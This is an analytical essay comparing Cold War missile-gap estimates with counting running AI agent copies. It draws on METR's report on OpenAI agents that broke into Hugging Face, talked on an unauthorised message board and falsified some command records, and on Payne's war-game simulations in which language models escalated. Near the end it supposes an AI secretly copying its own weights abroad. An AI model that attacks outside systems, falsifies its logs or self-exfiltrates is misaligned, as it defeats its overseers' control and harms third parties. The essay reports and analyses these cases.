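The figures closest to real counts all depend on the operators' own records. The most detailed concerns the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a contractor to OpenAI's offices and published the results in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In September, Anthropic published a figure for its own agents, which CNA reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

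| Agents counted | Number | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Launched by OpenAI in the test runs | At least tens of thousands | Information from OpenAI, with some quantities removed |
| Active on an unauthorised message board | About 1,200 | More than 70,000 messages and files |
| Took part in the attack on Hugging Face | About 700 | The messages and about 1,300 transcripts of agent runs |
| Working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August | About 30,000 | Anthropic's own measurement |

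Before METR's report, people believed that only one or two agents had attacked Hugging Face, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). That estimate was too low by a factor of several hundred. An outsider who knew how many agents OpenAI had launched could easily have overestimated the number of attackers instead. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than 3.5 percent joined the attack, so a count of launched agents would have been at least 28 times too high.

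METR's investigators had much better access than American analysts had in 1960, but they still found counting difficult. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but went back twice, partly because their data were incomplete. By the end, they believed they had a little over 90 percent of the relevant agents' activity on the board. Some of the transcripts seemed to stop early, and agents had also communicated through other channels.

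The records were too long for three people to read, so METR used AI agents to analyse them. One of those agents overlooked a large amount of data while preparing an early chart, and METR's staff didn't notice for some time. METR also found that in about 7 percent of the transcripts, an agent had replaced the record of a command with a false one. The cases it found were small tests and easy to spot, but METR couldn't rule out that some agents had altered their records successfully, which the Soviets couldn't do to photographs of their bombers.

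OpenAI said METR's figure was accurate, though OpenAI's own report gave no number. This confirmation is useful but not independent, because OpenAI had supplied the data.

The number of running agents also changed within days. OpenAI restarted its experiments on 7 July, and METR's data show more groups of agents starting on 10 and 11 July. A large share of the agents in two groups then stopped at the same time early on 12 July, for reasons METR didn't know. A rival's count from 11 July would have been badly outdated the next day.

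Anthropic's figure of 30,000 covers one internal platform, so it leaves out the copies that serve the company's customers. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* gives it as "over 30,000". No outside check has been reported. A rough calculation suggests that the figure is at least consistent with Anthropic's statement that it screened more than a billion agent decisions that month. If 30,000 agents ran day and night, each would make about 45 decisions an hour, or one every 80 seconds, which is a plausible pace for software doing research.

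Outsiders learned these numbers because two companies chose to share them. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report from a Georgetown University research centre, found that evidence about the automation of AI research depended almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. As with Khrushchev's voluntary statements about mass production, a company can publish the figures that suit it, to impress investors or reassure regulators.

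### Inspecting chips and inspecting their use

Fujimoto and Benz, two researchers at a US national laboratory, explain in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements, which experts from both sides can check. They give the example of a 1987 treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told the two apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads.

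Fujimoto and Benz find no equivalent for AI systems. Researchers can examine a model's internal workings, but the methods aren't yet good enough to produce evidence that all experts would accept. Fujimoto and Benz are discussing whether a model will behave harmfully, which is a harder question than how many copies are running. Chips are physical objects, so inspectors could in principle count them as they count missiles, which would verify the upper limit on the number of copies.

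To verify the number of copies, inspectors would need to know what the chips were doing. They could ask for the operator's records, but they would have to check that the records were complete and unaltered. They could instead measure electricity use, which might show whether the chips were busy, but not whether they were training a new model, running four copies of a large model or running 40 copies of a small one.

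The records can also reveal more than a rival is entitled to know. For the July incident, OpenAI removed some quantities from METR's report to protect its intellectual property. Later that year, Anthropic let METR study confidential data on the speed of Anthropic's research. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, acknowledged that Anthropic had redacted a lot and that this made METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster.

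Inspections of AI developers pose a dilemma similar to the one Coe and Vaynman describe for weapons inspections. An inspector who learns how a developer fits 40 copies on a chip may help a competitor do the same, which would increase the number of copies that the inspection was meant to limit.

Fujimoto and Benz cite an argument by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison that AI will be harder to control than nuclear weapons, partly because it is digital and advances happen in small laboratories and computing clusters. The worry is reasonable for new ideas and small models, but less convincing for an opponent with hundreds of thousands of copies of a leading model, which would need a great deal of hardware. Companies are already spending close to $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure, according to Epoch's article on who uses it. Observers can easily see construction on that scale, even if they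 can't see the copies.

### The United States and China

Claims that China is ahead of the United States in AI, or close behind it, can refer to chips, running copies or the ability of the models. The missile gap is a better comparison for some of these claims than for others.

Hidden hardware is the closest parallel. In a made-up example, suppose analysts can trace 1 million chips to a rival country through sales records and think smugglers brought in another 200,000 to 1 million. The total is then between 1.2 million and 2 million.

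In this example, even large uncertainty about smuggling changes the total by less than a factor of two, whereas the February 1960 forecast of Soviet launchers for mid-1961 was at least 35 times too high. If American analysts can trace most of China's chips in this way, they know much more about Chinese computing power than their predecessors knew about Soviet missiles. The error could be larger if they have also miscounted the legally acquired chips, or if most of the chips are idle.

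Ability is easier to compare when developers release their models. In 1960 the CIA could not get a Soviet ICBM to test, but anyone can download and test an open model, meaning one whose weights the developer has published. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a finding from May 2026 that open models were four months behind the best closed ones. Rivals cannot test unreleased models, just as the CIA could not test Soviet missiles. METR found that about 95 percent of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were copies of an internal OpenAI model not intended for release.

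Numbers of running copies are the hardest to compare. Anyone claiming that one country has more would need to estimate the number of chips, the number of copies per chip and roughly how many chips are doing other work. Without these numbers, readers have to take the claim on trust, as the Air Force asked people to do when it doubled the count of Bisons.

### Predicting an AI opponent's moves

Missile estimates went wrong partly because analysts misjudged what Soviet leaders wanted, so it matters how well an AI opponent and its rivals can predict each other. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested this kind of reasoning in simulated nuclear crises. Three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers, one with better technology and the other with stronger conventional forces.

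Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. A turn worked as follows:

1. Each model assessed the situation, its own abilities and its opponent's intentions.
2. It predicted the opponent's next action and stated how confident it was.
3. It chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match.
4. Both actions took effect at the same time.

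The models chose from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They received only verbal descriptions of the options, with no numbers to show which was more severe. Occasionally the game replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident. The game told that model about the accident but showed its opponent only the action.

The design makes prediction errors easy to measure, because each model forecasts the opponent's action before receiving any information about it. American estimators had to wait years for a comparable check. The design also makes some errors unavoidable, because no model could predict an opponent's accidents.

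The outcomes suggest that deadlines are another source of error. GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline but won 75 percent of those with one. An opponent that had learned to expect passive play from the games without deadlines would have been badly wrong in the others. An earlier experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, which Payne cites, compared language models with national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models were more aggressive than the experts and did not adjust meaningfully to different kinds of opponent.

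Payne's models never chose to accommodate an opponent or withdraw, though they sometimes reduced the level of violence. They responded to threats more often by escalating than by complying. Full strategic nuclear attacks occurred, but rarely.

These results come from very few games. GPT-5.2 won six of its 12 games against the other two models, so its 75 percent must mean six wins out of eight, which leaves only four games without a deadline. Its developer had also moved on to a newer model by July. Payne says simulations like this are useful only if researchers calibrate them against what is known about human reasoning. The models also explained their choices at length, but those explanations may not have caused the choices.

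Payne's experiment also doesn't test the missile-gap problem directly. The models had to guess the opponent's next move rather than how many weapons it had, and they played human leaders rather than AI systems with copies to protect. A closer test would give one player a false count of the other's forces and measure whether it became more cautious or more willing to attack.

### Striking at copies

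METR and Anthropic measured how many agents were running, not how anyone responded to the number, so any claim about how a rival would react to a wrong count of copies is an inference. The formal models suggest that overestimating an opponent's missiles increases the fear of an attack but reduces the hope of disarming the opponent. Overestimating an AI opponent's copies may increase the fear without reducing the hope.

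Suppose North runs its AI in three data centres, each with 10,000 chips, and South knows where they are. North would have 120,000 copies at 4 per chip and 1.2 million at 40. South may fear the larger number much more, but it would have the same three targets either way. If it had a 90 percent chance of destroying each, it would have a 73 percent chance of destroying all three. Overestimating the copies per chip would therefore increase South's fear without making an attack look any harder. Overestimating the number of missiles was less dangerous in this respect, because each extra launcher was normally another target.

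Some proposals would give South a reason to act on that fear. Fujimoto and Benz describe one called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states deter one another from seeking sole dominance in AI by threatening to sabotage any attempt. A state would have to judge from outside when a rival had gone too far. If it counted by the upper limit, it might sabotage a project that was using most of its chips for something harmless.

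South's 73 percent is also too optimistic if North has kept its weights anywhere else. North can't bring back a destroyed bomber, but it could restart its copies within minutes from one surviving file if it could find enough chips. To disarm North, South would have to destroy every copy of the file or all the hardware that could run it, including hardware North might rent or steal. North's second-strike force therefore depends much less on how many copies are running than on where it keeps the weights and what other chips it can reach.

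South could photograph every large data centre in North and still not know about a copy of an AI system on a disk in another country. If the system had put the copy there without telling its developer, South might not even know that it had a second opponent. Such a copy would be more like the unobserved agents in Dam's model than like the launchers General Power thought the Soviet Union was hiding, because Power knew whose launchers he was looking for.
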